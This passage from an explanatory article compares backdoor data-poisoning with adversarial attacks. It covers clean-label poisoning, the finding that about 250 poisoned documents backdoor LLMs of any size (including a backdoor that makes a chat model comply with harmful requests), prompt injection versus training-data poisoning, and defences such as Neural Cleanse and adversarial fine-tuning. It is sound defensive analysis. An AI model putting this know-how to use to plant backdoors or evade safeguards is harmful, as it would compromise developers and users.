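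The angle also depends on which images are attacked. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network to respond to the trigger only on images of one class, the angle fell to between 47° and 53°, even for the patch. Such a network has to recognise the object as well as the trigger, so the backdoor can't be a single separate feature.

### Making the trigger more useful than the bird

When the recorded label is correct, the rest of the image already predicts it, so the trigger adds little to the prediction. In the three-number model, a positive example with x₃ = 1 has a score of 3 before the model has learned anything about the trigger, so the example raises w₃ by only 0.05, about a twentieth as much as a dirty-label example does.

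Suppose the attacker first moves x₂ from 0.1 to −0.1. The true label is still positive because x₁ hasn't changed, but the score drops to 1 − 2 = −1. This adversarial perturbation raises the size of the gradient on w₃, the trigger's weight, to 0.73, so the model learns the trigger more strongly.

Turner and colleagues perturbed real images, computing the perturbations on a separate, adversarially trained network. They limited each perturbation to an ℓ2-norm of 300, with pixel values from 0 to 255, which is a change of about 5 per colour value if spread evenly. Every image they inspected still matched its label. With only 75 such images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes.

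A person would see one of these pictures as a correctly labelled bird, but it may contain features that a network treats as strong evidence for "frog". The network then needs the trigger to predict "bird", so the perturbation gives a clean-label example much of the effect of a dirty-label one.

The loss during training supports this explanation. With the trigger present, the poisoned pictures had about as low a loss as clean pictures, and often a lower one. When Turner and colleagues removed the trigger from the same pictures, the loss stayed high throughout training, although the network classified ordinary test images well. The network had learned to label the poisoned pictures mainly by their trigger. When they poisoned every picture of the target class, the network relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified pictures of that class when the trigger was absent.

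Adding a little random noise to the poisoned pictures made the attack stronger, but adding a lot made it weaker, so making pictures harder to recognise isn't enough by itself. Turner and colleagues suggest that a very noisy picture contains too little evidence for any class, so a network can fit it with only a weak link between trigger and label. That link is then too weak to change the network's prediction on a clear picture of a frog. An adversarial perturbation instead adds evidence for a wrong class, so the network has to learn a link strong enough to outweigh that evidence.

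According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned data than dirty-label ones and succeed less often. The difference depends on the method, though. *Narcissus* (2022) reports a clean-label attack that succeeded with 0.05% of the training set poisoned. The attacker had seen examples only of the target class.

The trigger doesn't have to appear in the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes an attack that alters correctly labelled images so that the network represents them much as it would represent images containing the trigger. It also describes text attacks whose poisoned sentences contain none of the trigger's words. In both cases the network learns to respond to a feature of its internal representation, and the visible trigger is just one way to activate that feature.

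### The number of poisoned examples

Researchers often report the poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker controls. Judging by the three-number model, this rate can be misleading. Adding a million clean examples would lower the rate but wouldn't weaken the total push on w₃, because x₃ is 0 in all of them.

Image experiments are consistent with this but don't test it thoroughly. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the original dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, about 75 poisoned images were enough for it to work. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between poisoning rates of 1%, 10% and 50%. But 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set is already 500 images, so their comparison doesn't show how few are needed.

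*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test on language models by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text, as is usual. To make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to this text. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict.

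The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

In these runs, larger models were also trained on more clean text. The extra text might have diluted the poison, while larger models might have needed fewer examples to learn, so the two effects could have cancelled out. To separate them, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well, which suggests that dilution had little effect.

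They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished chat model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. However, in other runs, which continued a language model's initial training, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell within the same training step, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

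The resemblance to Manoj and Blum's result is suggestive but limited to one point, that the amount of clean data matters little. Their theorem doesn't cover language models. It applies to binary classifiers and to a learner that fits every training example. Its sufficient number of poisoned examples also grows with the VC dimension, whereas the number in the language-model experiments stayed about the same as the parameter count rose more than twentyfold. These findings don't contradict each other, since the theorem gives a sufficient number, not the minimum.

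When Souly and colleagues continued training a backdoored language model on clean text alone, the success rate of the backdoor, which switched the model's output to German, slowly fell. But the patch-triggered backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' image network survived similar training. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and didn't check whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

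### What clean examples contribute

Poisoning that aims only to make a model worse follows a different rule from backdoor poisoning. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the training text of language models without planting a trigger. The damage to performance on clean text grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. A likely reason for the difference is that corrupted text without a trigger affects the same predictions as clean text, so more clean text can outweigh it.

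Two later fine-tuning studies show that clean examples also help define a backdoor. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 experiments on a model that operates software tools. They found that whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, and that no attack succeeded with fewer than 750. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often misbehaved even without the trigger.

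*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a case in which clean data made a backdoor stronger. The trigger was a user's name, Michael, and the backdoored behaviour was answering in German. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the model answered triggered prompts in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and never when all of them were. Training on up to twenty times as many poisoned examples, with no clean ones, raised the rate to at most 4%. When every training prompt comes from Michael, the name doesn't help predict which kind of response follows. Including clean examples, with other names or none, makes it predictive.

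## How the two threat models differ

The spammer who adds magic words to an email and the one who plants Pascal's sentence in the training mail both want to get an advertisement past a filter. The first has to work out which words the filter trusts, while the second has to get into the training data. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. Calling a model "robust" means little without specifying these, because no classifier can withstand an attacker who can rewrite its parameters at will.

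NIST's taxonomy (AI 100-2, latest final edition March 2025) classifies attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models, it lists three goals: disrupting the service (an availability breakdown), making the model produce outputs the attacker wants (an integrity violation) and extracting confidential information (a privacy compromise). Adversarial attacks, which NIST calls evasion, and backdoor attacks are both integrity violations, so the attacker's goal doesn't distinguish them.

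The two threat models assume different attacker capabilities. Attackers may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at test time. They may also be able to query the model and see its answers. A "label limit" may prevent them from choosing the labels of the examples they plant. In NIST's scheme, evasion requires control of test inputs or query access, while a backdoor attack normally requires control of both training data and test inputs.

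NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on November 9 and is accepting comments until December 18. The draft focuses on agentic systems, in which a model takes actions such as browsing the web, but it still sorts attacks by stage, goals, capabilities and knowledge.

### The attacks as optimisation problems

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, write each attack as a search for the smallest sufficient change. For an adversarial attack on one input x, the attacker solves

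$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_\theta(x + \delta) \neq f_\theta(x)$$

A backdoor attacker also chooses new parameters θ\*:

$$\min_{\theta^*,\, \delta} \; \|\theta^* - \theta\| + \lambda \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to, for every } x, \quad f_{\theta^*}(x) = f_\theta(x) \;\text{ and }\; f_{\theta^*}(x + \delta) \neq f_\theta(x)$$

λ sets the weight of the trigger's size relative to the size of the change to the model. The backdoored model must answer every clean input as before, and a single δ must work on all inputs. With a fixed target label, δ can work only on inputs that the model doesn't already give that label. Both problems use the prediction-change test, so neither requires the true label to stay the same.

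In the three-number model with weights (1, 20, 0), a positive clean input has a score of 3, and an adversarial attacker can make the score negative by lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.15. A negative input has a score of −3, so a backdoor attacker who wants it classified as positive has to make w₃ · x₃ greater than 3. A trigger with x₃ = 1 needs w₃ to be above 3, and a fainter trigger with x₃ = 0.1 needs w₃ to be above 30. The backdoor attacker can therefore make the trigger less conspicuous by changing the model more.

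Jin and colleagues note that the backdoor problem is hard to solve directly. In the original BadNets attack, the attacker simply picked a trigger and trained a model to respond to it.

### Finding a feature or planting one

An adversarial attacker searches for a feature the model already uses, while a backdoor attacker chooses a feature and makes the model use it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov similarly write that adversarial examples require the attacker to analyse the model to find features it treats as evidence for a class, whereas a backdoor attacker can introduce such a feature during training.

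An adversarial attacker exploits a weakness already in the model, which may be a non-robust feature or a bug. A backdoor attacker normally has to create the weakness, because a model trained without tampering would normally ignore an artificial trigger. Most of the other differences between the two threat models follow from this one.

| | Adversarial attack | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training | Usually before or during training, and again when the model is in use |
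| What the attacker alters | The input | The training data, code or parameters, and usually the input |
| What the attacker must know about the model | Its parameters, its answers to queries, or how a similar model behaves | Often nothing |
| Access at test time | Necessary | Usually necessary, but not if ordinary inputs already contain the trigger |
| Does one pattern serve all inputs? | Usually not | Usually |
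| What limits the change | The size of the perturbation | The number of poisoned examples and the accuracy on clean data |
| Evidence for the defender | Altered inputs and any suspicious queries | Poisoned examples or altered code, the model itself, and inputs with the trigger |

An adversarial attacker needs some information about which features the model uses. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters, and can use the gradient to compute a perturbation. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also compute the perturbation on a substitute model and rely on it to fool the target model too.

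Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods than researchers do. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made by simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. The search for a feature that fools a model can therefore be little more than trial and error.

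A backdoor attacker can choose the trigger without knowing anything about the model. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, add that this freedom makes backdoors more reliable in physical scenes, because the attacker can pick a trigger that survives changes in viewpoint and lighting. The trigger can also be as small as a single pixel, as in a backdoor that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted in an ImageNet model. In another of their experiments, the trigger switched a model from counting faces to identifying particular people. They cite an adversarial attack that also switched a model's task, but its perturbation covered almost 90% of the image.

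**Access at test time.** NIST's statement that backdoors require control of both training data and test inputs is too strict. Its own discussion also allows for backdoors inserted through control of the source code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also describe backdoors that need no change to the input at test time. For example, a model might classify every film review that mentions a certain name as positive. The name still has to appear in a review, but the reviewer could be someone who has never heard of the attack.

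An adversarial perturbation usually has to stay within a size limit ε, while a backdoor trigger, such as a joke at the end of an email, can be large and conspicuous as long as it leaves the true label unchanged. The backdoor attacker is more constrained during training. They may be able to plant only a few examples, though a few hundred or fewer have often been enough, and a drop in clean accuracy could alert the developer.

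An adversarial attack leaves no trace in the training data or the parameters, because it does not exist until someone alters an input. Before release, a developer can study the model's weaknesses but not the attack itself. A backdoor exists as soon as the model has learned it, so a defender may be able to find it before anyone uses it. The evidence available to a defender varies; for instance, a customer who downloads a finished model seldom has its training data.

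Jin and colleagues argue that the altered inputs also differ in how far they lie from the boundary between two classes. An attacker who wants the smallest possible adversarial perturbation stops just past the boundary, while a trigger has to move all inputs across it and so moves many of them well beyond it. Slight random changes to the model's parameters should therefore often change its prediction for an adversarial example. Its prediction for a triggered input should stay the same even under changes large enough to disrupt its predictions for ordinary inputs.

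In one study, four adapted methods for detecting adversarial examples detected triggered inputs more accurately than the adversarial examples they were designed for. A geometric explanation is that triggers push inputs far past the decision boundary, while adversarial perturbations leave them close to it. This fits attacks that minimise the perturbation better than it fits projected gradient descent, which keeps raising the loss within a fixed limit on the perturbation and can also push an input far past the boundary.

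**Timing.** Training and use overlap when a model keeps learning from the inputs it receives. The two threat models then differ in whether the attacker's input changes the model's parameters, not in when it arrives. For example, NIST reports that attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail in an attempt to poison its spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. The filter was already in service, but its developers kept updating it on new mail.

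### A pattern that works on many inputs without poisoning

A universal perturbation is a single change that makes a model misclassify most inputs it is added to. An adversarial patch does the same with a conspicuous printed pattern. Neither attack requires access to the training data. NIST reports that universal perturbations computed on one network often work on networks with other designs, which suggests that the networks have similar boundaries between classes.

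Gao and colleagues call this a "ghost" backdoor because its effect resembles a backdoor's, although nobody planted one. They note that an attacker can choose any trigger but has to derive a universal patch from the model, and that triggers usually succeed more often than patches, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

The three-number model has a universal perturbation too. With weights (1, 20, 0), adding 0.2 to x₂ changes the score of every negative clean input to

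$$-1 + 20 \cdot (-0.1 + 0.2) = +1$$

and leaves every positive input positive. In the backdoored model with weights (1, 20, 4), setting x₃ to 1 also gives every negative input a score of +1. The true labels stay the same in both cases. Someone who saw only these answers could not tell which model had a backdoor.

Backdoor and adversarial attacks differ in whether the attacker altered the model to make it respond to a task-irrelevant feature. This difference separates even attacks that look alike in the physical world. NIST describes adversarial attacks in which printed eyeglass frames, designed to exploit the model, mislead honestly trained face-recognition systems. It also describes backdoor attacks in which the attacker poisoned the systems so that they respond to ordinary sunglasses.

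A defender who doesn't know how a model was trained could test the pattern on another model trained on data known to be clean. If the pattern works on that model too, poisoning is an unlikely explanation. If it fails, the pattern may be a trigger, but it may also exploit a bug specific to the first model.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that ordinary pixel-pattern backdoors have a "strictly inferior threat model" if a universal perturbation can produce the same effect on an unmodified model, because the backdoor attacker has to change the model first. This holds where both attacks produce the same effect. But a backdoor can also be triggered by a single pixel or by a feature that ordinary inputs already contain, which a universal perturbation usually can't match.

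### Poisoning without a trigger

An attacker can also poison training data simply to make a model useless. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* gives the example of SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from the words in labelled messages. The attacker puts words from legitimate email into messages that will be labelled as spam. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail, which the attacker doesn't need to alter.

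NIST's taxonomy distinguishes poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. An attacker who poisons training data to cause a large fall in accuracy wants an availability breakdown, so the attack isn't a backdoor. Routine tests usually reveal such a fall, but they are less likely to reveal a backdoor because a backdoor attacker tries to keep accuracy on clean data unchanged.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify only a few chosen inputs. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* mentions an attack that changes how a speech recognition system classifies one particular digit spoken by one particular person. Like a backdoor attack, this violates integrity and can leave overall accuracy intact, so the attacker's goal doesn't distinguish the two. An attack counts as a backdoor if it includes a trigger that someone can add to other inputs, which is not the case when the attacker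 has fixed the affected inputs in advance.

Subpopulation poisoning, where the attacker makes a model fail on every input that shares certain features, is harder to classify. NIST lists it under targeted poisoning, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mention a concurrent paper on such an attack as a rare example of a backdoor that requires no change to the input.

A reasonable way to distinguish a backdoor from targeted poisoning is to ask whether someone could move an unaffected input into the affected group without changing its true label. Adding a name to a film review would do this, so the name works as a trigger. If the group consists of recordings of one person's voice, no simple addition will move another recording into it, so "targeted poisoning" is the better description. Some cases are still borderline, since software can imitate a voice.

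### Backdoors in code or parameters

Poisoned data is only one way to plant a backdoor. Gao and colleagues list six openings for an attacker:

- the software used for training
- a company that trains the model on a customer's behalf
- a ready-made model that the developer builds on
- the collection of training data
- collaborative learning, in which many participants train a shared model
- the finished model after its release

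A model has a backdoor if an attacker altered it to answer a trigger with a chosen output, regardless of when or how they did so. An attacker can therefore create a backdoor without interfering with training, by editing the parameters of a finished model. NIST calls attacks on the parameters themselves "model poisoning" and attacks on training examples "data poisoning", and either can produce a backdoor.

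How an attacker plants a backdoor affects where evidence of it can be found. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov study an attacker who changes the code that computes the loss but never sees the training data or the resulting model. The altered code creates poisoned examples during training, so the developer's stored dataset remains clean and inspecting it would not reveal the attack.

They suggest reviewing code changes carefully and checking during training that the program's calculations match a version an expert has approved, because the attacker's extra goal adds calculations. Gao and colleagues point out that attacking code requires the least access to a victim's data or model but could affect the most victims, since many developers build on the same software.

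In collaborative (federated) learning, participants send changes to the model instead of their data. NIST reports that most backdoors planted through these changes fade if the participants the attacker controls stop contributing regularly, though they last longer in parameters that the rest of the training hardly uses. This longer survival fits the idea that triggers use whatever clean data do not constrain.

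### One attacker at both stages

A backdoor attacker already acts twice, by altering the model and then presenting the trigger, but usually chooses the trigger without much calculation. Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, study an attacker who optimises the input and the model together. In slightly simplified notation, this attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in T} \left[ \min_{x' \in S(x)} L(x', t, \theta) \right]$$

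T is the set of inputs that the attacker wants the model to misclassify, t is the target label, and S(x) contains the permitted versions of x. Θ contains the permitted versions of the model, for instance those whose predictions on a set of reference inputs stay close to the original model's. The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, but has a second minimum instead of the maximum, because the attacker chooses both the input and the parameters, and each choice helps the other.

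Familiar attacks are special cases of the formula. It describes an adversarial attack if Θ contains only the original model and T contains a single input, poisoning without a trigger if S(x) contains only x, and a backdoor if all inputs must receive the same change and the same target label.

Pang and colleagues describe a trade-off between fidelity and specificity. Changing the input reduces fidelity, which is the input's resemblance to the original. Changing the model reduces specificity, because the model's answers to other inputs may change as well. To succeed, an attacker must give up some fidelity, some specificity, or both, but can lose less of one by giving up more of the other.

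Their experiments, which included skin-cancer screening, showed what they call mutual reinforcement, where each kind of change makes the other much more effective. A small example shows one way this can happen. Give the three-number model the weights (1, 20, 2), so that its backdoor is too weak to work alone, and take a negative clean input:

| Change to the input | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
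| None | −3 | Negative |
| x₃ set to 1 | −1 | Negative |
| x₂ raised by 0.1 | −1 | Negative |
| Both changes | +1 | Positive |

The two changes always succeed together but never alone, because their effects on the score simply add up and the answer changes only when the total crosses zero. The trigger's contribution is also a product, w₃ · x₃, so doubling both the weight and the trigger quadruples it. Nonlinear networks may have further interactions, and Pang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the effect in a simplified setting.

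If attacks are classified by what the attacker altered, this is a backdoor attack, because the model has changed. But calling it only a backdoor would leave out the adversarial part. In the example, a defender who tested only the trigger, or only perturbations of x₂ up to 0.1, would conclude that the model was safe. Pang and colleagues therefore recommend examining changes to the input and to the model together.

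Their formula covers so many attacks because, as they say, it makes no assumptions about the attacker's access or resources. It describes what the attacker wants and must preserve. To choose a defence, a developer also has to know the rest of the threat model, which is whether the attacker needs a copy of the model, a way to add to its training data, or only a chance to submit an email.

### Hostile text in language models

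NIST makes a similar division for generative models. In prompt injection, hostile text reaches a trained model while it is in use. The injection is indirect when the text is in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email. Data poisoning and backdoor poisoning instead place the hostile text in the training data.

It may not be possible to tell the two threats apart from the text alone. An assistant might read a web page to answer a question, and a developer might later collect the same page to train a new model. The page influences one task when the assistant reads it, but may influence every copy of the new model when it is used for training.

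The appropriate controls depend on how the attack reaches the model. To defend against hostile text that the model reads during use, a developer can keep outside material separate from the user's instructions, restrict what the model may do after reading that material, and require the user's approval for consequential actions. If someone removes the text, the model will no longer encounter it in later tasks.

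To defend against planted training text, the developer needs to know where the data came from, control who can change it, and test the model before release. For poisoning in general, NIST recommends access controls, data cleaning, and records that verify a dataset's origin and integrity. Deleting a web page that contains planted text after training doesn't undo what the model has learned from it. A low share of untrusted text is also little reassurance, because the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share.

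Some systems look up documents in a database before they answer. Hostile text in such a database can affect many users for a long time, as poisoned training data can. But the text doesn't change the model's parameters, so deleting the document removes its influence. The distinction between the two threat models again depends on whether the text altered the model.

When a system learns from its conversations as they take place, each message is an input when it arrives and may soon become a training example, so the developer needs both sets of controls. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned this way. NIST counts it as an early real-world case of poisoning, because users corrupted it within a day and Microsoft took it down.

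The two kinds of text also differ in how a filter can detect them. An injected instruction usually has to make sense to the model, because it works through the model's existing ability to follow instructions, so a filter may recognise it as a command. A planted trigger can be an ordinary name or a meaningless string, so a filter has no basis for flagging it when the model is in use unless the defender already knows what the model has learned to do with it.

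## Using adversarial search to find and remove backdoors

A developer who receives a finished model can't easily tell whether it has a backdoor, because the model works normally without the trigger. But an adversarial attack searches for edits to the input that change the model's answer, and adding the trigger is one such edit. If a backdoored model relies on the trigger as it does on other features, an adversarial search should tend to find the trigger.

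In the three-number model, the most efficient small change to an input alters each number in proportion to its weight. If a backdoored model has the weights (1, 0, 4), and so doesn't use the non-robust feature x₂, the part of this change along the trigger x₃ is 97% as long as the whole change. With the weights (1, 20, 4), it is only 20% as long, because most of the change goes into x₂. This suggests that an adversarial search can miss a trigger if the model has a natural weakness that is easier to exploit.

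The experiments described here date from 2019 to 2024. They used image classifiers that are small by current standards, many of them trained on CIFAR-10 or on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Their success rates are weak evidence about large language models.

### Where untargeted attacks land

An untargeted attack tries to make a model's answer wrong without aiming for any particular wrong answer. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) ran such attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The wrong answers from an unpoisoned network were spread about evenly over the nine other classes, roughly 11% each. A backdoored network classified more than 40% of the altered images as the backdoor's target class, whichever class that was.

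Niu, Sun and colleagues extended this work in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024). They found the same tendency with other attack methods and perturbation limits. They also compared the networks' features at the last layer before classification. The table shows how far the features of a backdoored network's adversarial examples were from those of two other groups of images. Lower numbers mean greater similarity.

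| Trigger | CIFAR-10: to triggered images | CIFAR-10: to a clean network's adversarial examples | GTSRB: to triggered images | GTSRB: to a clean network's adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 0.97 | 2.09 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| Faint stripes | 0.93 | 1.86 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| Blended pattern | 0.82 | 1.60 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| Pattern that depends on the image | 0.75 | 1.64 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
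| Slight warping | 0.90 | 2.64 | 1.10 | 1.84 |

The adversarial examples were closer to the triggered images in all ten comparisons. However, this layer feeds directly into the choice of class, so images that get the same label tend to have similar features there. Triggered images and many of the adversarial examples get the target label, so they would be somewhat similar even if the perturbations had nothing in common with the trigger. In Niu and colleagues' plot of the features, ordinary images of the target class lie in the same region. The share of attacks that produce the target label is therefore better evidence than the distances.

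Both papers also give a proof for linear classifiers. Let P be the trigger, r the adversarial perturbation and r⊥ the part of r that lies along P. If the attacker has poisoned ℓ examples, then under certain assumptions

$$\frac{|r_\perp|}{|r|} \ge \left[\,1 + (1+\sqrt{2})^2 \left(1 + \frac{c}{\ell\,|P|^2}\right)^2\,\right]^{-1/2}$$

where c is a positive number that shrinks as the classifier separates the clean examples more widely. More poisoned examples or a stronger trigger raise the guaranteed share. Mu and Niu's teams conclude that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger, but the right-hand side can never exceed about 0.38, which allows an angle of up to 67.5° between the two. That is still far from chance. A random direction in the space of CIFAR-10 images, which consist of 3,072 numbers, would typically have a share of about 0.02.

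### Removing a backdoor with adversarial examples

If adversarial examples resemble triggered images, a defender can use them to weaken the backdoor without knowing the trigger. The simplest version of the method needs a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, about 5% of the training set in these experiments:

1. Compute an untargeted adversarial perturbation for each image, using the backdoored network.
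2. Fine-tune the network on the perturbed images with their original labels.
3. Fine-tune it again on the unaltered images to recover accuracy.

The backdoor depends on a strong link between the trigger and one label. The second step trains the network on images that activate some of the same features as the trigger but carry many different labels, which should break this link.

Niu and colleagues also developed a longer version for defenders whose small dataset may itself contain poisoned images. It first filters out suspicious images with a statistical test, then repeats a cycle that starts with the two rounds of fine-tuning. After these, it averages the network's parameters with those from earlier cycles. It then looks for images that the averaged network and the original backdoored network classify differently, since these are probably poisoned, and applies the statistical test again.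 Finally, it trains the network away from the recorded labels of the images it has identified.

The table shows accuracy on clean images, then attack success rate, for CIFAR-10. Ordinary fine-tuning on the clean images is included for comparison.

| Trigger | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Simple version | Longer version, some images poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 94.7% / 100% | 85.8% / 6.5% | 94.2% / 1.1% | 93.3% / 1.4% |
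| Faint stripes | 94.8% / 99.0% | 87.3% / 4.1% | 93.4% / 1.4% | 92.5% / 0.3% |
| Blended pattern | 94.6% / 100% | 87.5% / 11.3% | 94.0% / 0.9% | 92.0% / 0.6% |
| Pattern that depends on the image | 94.7% / 99.2% | 94.0% / 8.8% | 93.0% / 1.1% | 92.3% / 0.5% |
| Slight warping | 94.2% / 99.5% | 93.4% / 12.8% | 94.3% / 0.5% | 94.1% / 0.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning alone removed most of each backdoor, though it lowered accuracy by seven to nine points for three of the triggers. The adversarial examples made a much clearer difference on ten classes of ImageNet, where the patch still succeeded 95.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. The simple version reduced that to 1.7% and lowered accuracy by about five points.

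These results show that the method works on these networks, but they do not establish why. Training on any strong perturbations might disturb a backdoor by changing many features at once. Fine-tuning on perturbations computed from a separate, clean network would help distinguish this explanation from the one given.

The 2022 version was less effective without clean images. The patch still succeeded 11.3% of the time, because the filtering missed some patched images and a few are enough to sustain such a backdoor.

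As the backdoor fades, the fine-tuning becomes ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the longer version produced a network with 76.1% accuracy under adversarial attack, compared with 77.5% for standard adversarial training and almost zero for normal training. These attacks were probably fairly mild, since Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had only 46% accuracy under attack on the same dataset.

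### Searching for the smallest trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, start from the fact that a trigger sends images of every other class to the target class. The smallest pattern that can do this can't be larger than the trigger. If $\delta_{\forall \to t}$ is the size of the smallest pattern that sends all inputs to class t, and $T_t$ is a trigger for that class, they expect

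$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_{\forall \to i}$$

For each class, the method uses optimisation to search for the smallest set of pixels, with their colours, that makes the model assign all the test images to that class. It then flags any class whose pattern has unusually few pixels. The defender can use that pattern to block suspicious inputs or to retrain the model to ignore it.

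The left-hand inequality follows from the definition of a trigger, but the right-hand one is an assumption about the model. An unpoisoned model also has universal perturbations, and they need not be equally large for every class. For example, adding 2 to every score of the clean three-number model with weights (1, 20, 0) gives positive inputs a score of 5 and negative ones −1, so the model still classifies all clean data correctly. Raising x₂ by slightly more than 0.05 then causes every negative input to be classified as positive, while causing every positive input to be classified as negative requires lowering x₂ by more than 0.25. A defender who compared the sizes of these changes might wrongly suspect a backdoor targeting the positive class.

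Khaddaj and colleagues could fool an ImageNet classifier by adding a tennis ball to a picture. Similarly, a search of that classifier for the class "tennis ball" might well return a small, ball-like pattern that nobody planted. An unusually small pattern is therefore a reason to investigate a model further, but it doesn't prove that someone poisoned it.

A natural weakness can also keep the search from finding a backdoor. In the backdoored model with weights (1, 20, 4), the search can turn every negative input positive by raising x₃ by just over 0.75 or x₂ by just over 0.15. It would choose x₂, the smaller change, as it would in the same model without the backdoor.

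Neural Cleanse can work against large triggers, even though they should be harder to find. The inequality is useful only if the trigger is small, because a trigger as large as the natural patterns for other classes need not make the target class stand out. But when Mu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of the blended pattern from 100% to 0.6% and that of the stripes from 99% to 1.8%, although both triggers spread across the image. This is probably because the network also responds to smaller patterns than the one the attacker planted.

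Triggers that depend on the image were a more serious problem. Neural Cleanse looks for one fixed pattern, and on CIFAR-10 it left the success rates of the image-dependent pattern and the warping unchanged at over 99%. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, it cut the warping's success rate from 99.9% to 34.2%. Wang, Mei and colleagues add in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods of this kind assume a static pattern of pixels, so they miss triggers that change an image's style.

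An attacker can also defeat the comparison between classes. In one of Mu and colleagues' tests, the backdoor moved each class to the next one in the list, so no single class was the target for all images. Neural Cleanse didn't reduce the success rate of any of the five triggers in that test. The comparison also fails when an attacker plants separate triggers for many classes, because small patterns are then no longer unusual. According to its developers, the method can't detect backdoors once more than 36% of the classes have one.

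Running one search per class is practical for a classifier with 43 classes of traffic sign, but a language model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes to search, so a defender would first have to guess what kind of behaviour the attacker wanted.

### Working triggers that nobody planted

In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) asked whether someone without the original trigger could control a backdoored classifier. They assumed this person had access to the finished model and some test images, but not to the training data.

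Adversarial perturbations of an ordinary network look like noise, so a trigger is hard to see in them. Sun and colleagues therefore built a more robust version of the classifier without retraining it. They made many copies of an image with random noise added, used a second network to clean up each copy, and took the classifier's most common answer. Large adversarial perturbations of this version often contained patches of dense colour related to the trigger. A person then chose a suspicious patch and either cropped it or made a plain square of the same colour. Sun and colleagues tested these patterns as triggers on the original classifier.

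The table shows success rates for classifiers with five ImageNet classes.

| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Original trigger | Best new trigger | Random crop from the same perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with false labels (BadNets) | 72.6% | 89.2% | 11.0% |
| Trigger hidden during training | 74.6% | 82.3% | 14.3% |
| Clean-label attack | 59.0% | 67.9% | 18.0% |

The comparison favours the new triggers, because the researchers could try several and report the best, and they used only 200 test images. But the new triggers clearly worked, and some looked very different from the original. When Sun and colleagues applied the same procedure to clean classifiers, the resulting patches caused few errors, so the new triggers are unlikely to be patches that would fool any network.

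One explanation is that a network trained on poisoned data learns a broader feature than the exact pattern in the poisoned images. If every poisoned image contains a multicoloured square, the network can fit the recorded labels by responding to only some of the square's colours. The attacker therefore doesn't fully control which feature the network learns from the trigger.

When several patterns trigger a backdoor, a defender can detect it by finding any one of them. But the extra patterns complicate removal, because a network that has learned to ignore one recovered pattern may still respond to others. Someone other than the attacker can also find a working pattern and use the backdoor.

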